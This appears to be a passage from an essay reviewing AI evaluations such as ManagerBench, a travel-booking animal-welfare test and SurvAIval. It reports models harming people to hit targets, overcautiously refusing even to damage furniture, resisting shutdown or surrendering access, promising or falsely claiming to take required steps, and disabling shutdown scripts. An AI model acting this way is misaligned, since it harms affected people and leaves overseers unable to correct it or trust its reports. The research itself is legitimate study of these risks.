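In *ManagerBench* (2025), by Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, a model manages a business and must choose between an action that meets its target but harms some people and a harmless one that misses the target. On a farm, for example, the more productive method might injure some workers. In a second set of cases, the action that meets the target damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would go ahead. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm, and the figures for objects also include the few cases without a clear answer.

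| Model | Harm to people | Harm to objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 87% |

Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to protect people best, but it was almost as careful to avoid damaging furniture. GPT-4o harmed people in more than half of the cases, but it distinguished much more sharply between people and furniture. Avoiding harm to people is therefore not the same as valuing them.

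The models that harmed people recognized the harm, since their ratings of it agreed with people's, but they put the target first. The most cautious models barely changed their behavior when the gain from causing harm rose from 10 to 50 percent, so they acted more as if they were following a rule than weighing the harm against the gain. As with the Endangered Species Act, such protection depends on how easily someone can change the rule. Adding a sentence that stressed the goal's importance reduced some models' avoidance of harm by ten percentage points or more.

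In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues tested the reverse effect on ten models that booked trips for customers. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. On average, 65 percent of the options avoided exploiting animals. Claude Opus 4.8 chose such an option 64.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 19 percent.

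Random choice is an imperfect baseline because the researchers wrote the requests so that the harmful option fitted best. A model could score badly just by giving customers what they seemed to want. But when the prompt described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places, the models chose harmless options 17 to 77 percentage points more often. They could evidently identify which trips were bad for animals, but didn't act on that information until the prompt mentioned caring about animals.

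The models also did better on activities whose cruelty the public discusses more. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time. This link to publicity is uncertain because there were only 13 scenarios, but it resembles donors' preference for famous species.

### Giving up access and computing power

An AI that spares humans may also have to accept less for itself. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models, some of them recent, in 142 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, a person hands an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or report its own mistake. In one, the agent works in a hospital pharmacy and has to report a fault in its own checks on drug doses.

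In 26.4 percent of nearly 7,000 runs, the agent protested, stalled, misled the person or blocked the step. The rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 percent, but often by handing the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable. In 70 percent of the self-preservation cases, the person never got what they needed.

Agents resisted most often, in 69 percent of runs, when someone asked them to give up access or computing power. All 15 models resisted such requests at least some of the time. The figure comes from only a few scenarios, but it gives some reason to doubt that an AI will leave humans the resources it hardly needs.

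Some of the resistance was for the sake of people. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. So concern for people can make an AI harder to control.

When agents protected themselves, their words matched their actions only 43 percent of the time. In 35 percent of the self-protection cases, the agent promised to take the required step but never did, and in another 9 percent it falsely claimed to have taken it already. Someone who read only the conversation could have mistaken either response for obedience.

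Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which agents disabled a script for shutting them down. Stronger instructions to allow the shutdown reduced this sabotage in most models but did not eliminate it.

### Less alarming and less reassuring

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's apparently bad preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. If GPT-4o's ranking of countries doesn't influence what it does, Americans have little to fear from that ranking. But the same reasoning applies to good preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models increasingly disliked outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, which is little reassurance if such preferences don't guide what the models do.

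If a model's preferences are only loosely connected to its actions, its good preferences are less reassuring and its bad ones less alarming, but the first effect is larger. A good preference keeps people safe only if the model acts on it nearly every time, while acting on a bad preference even once may do permanent harm.

The connection between what models prefer and what they do may also become stronger. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer in their own words, the largest ones named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time, and smaller ones did so less often. If this trend continues, it will matter more what models prefer and whether their preferences still change from one setting to another.

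None of these tests reproduces the situation of a far more powerful AI. The models managed imaginary farms and booked imaginary trips, and people could switch them off afterwards. Telling agents in *SurvAIval* that they were in a test lowered self-preservation only from 68 to 60 percent, so those agents were probably not behaving well only because they thought they were being tested. But an AI that no longer had to account for what people might do to it could behave differently, and developers would probably have trained it differently too. Writing a Reddit post can change how a model ranks human lives, and gaining control of the world might change that ranking much more.

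The experiments so far also could not detect concern as slight as the kind Greenblatt's argument relies on. A model that injures farm workers to raise output by 10 percent might still give up a billionth of its resources to keep humanity alive.
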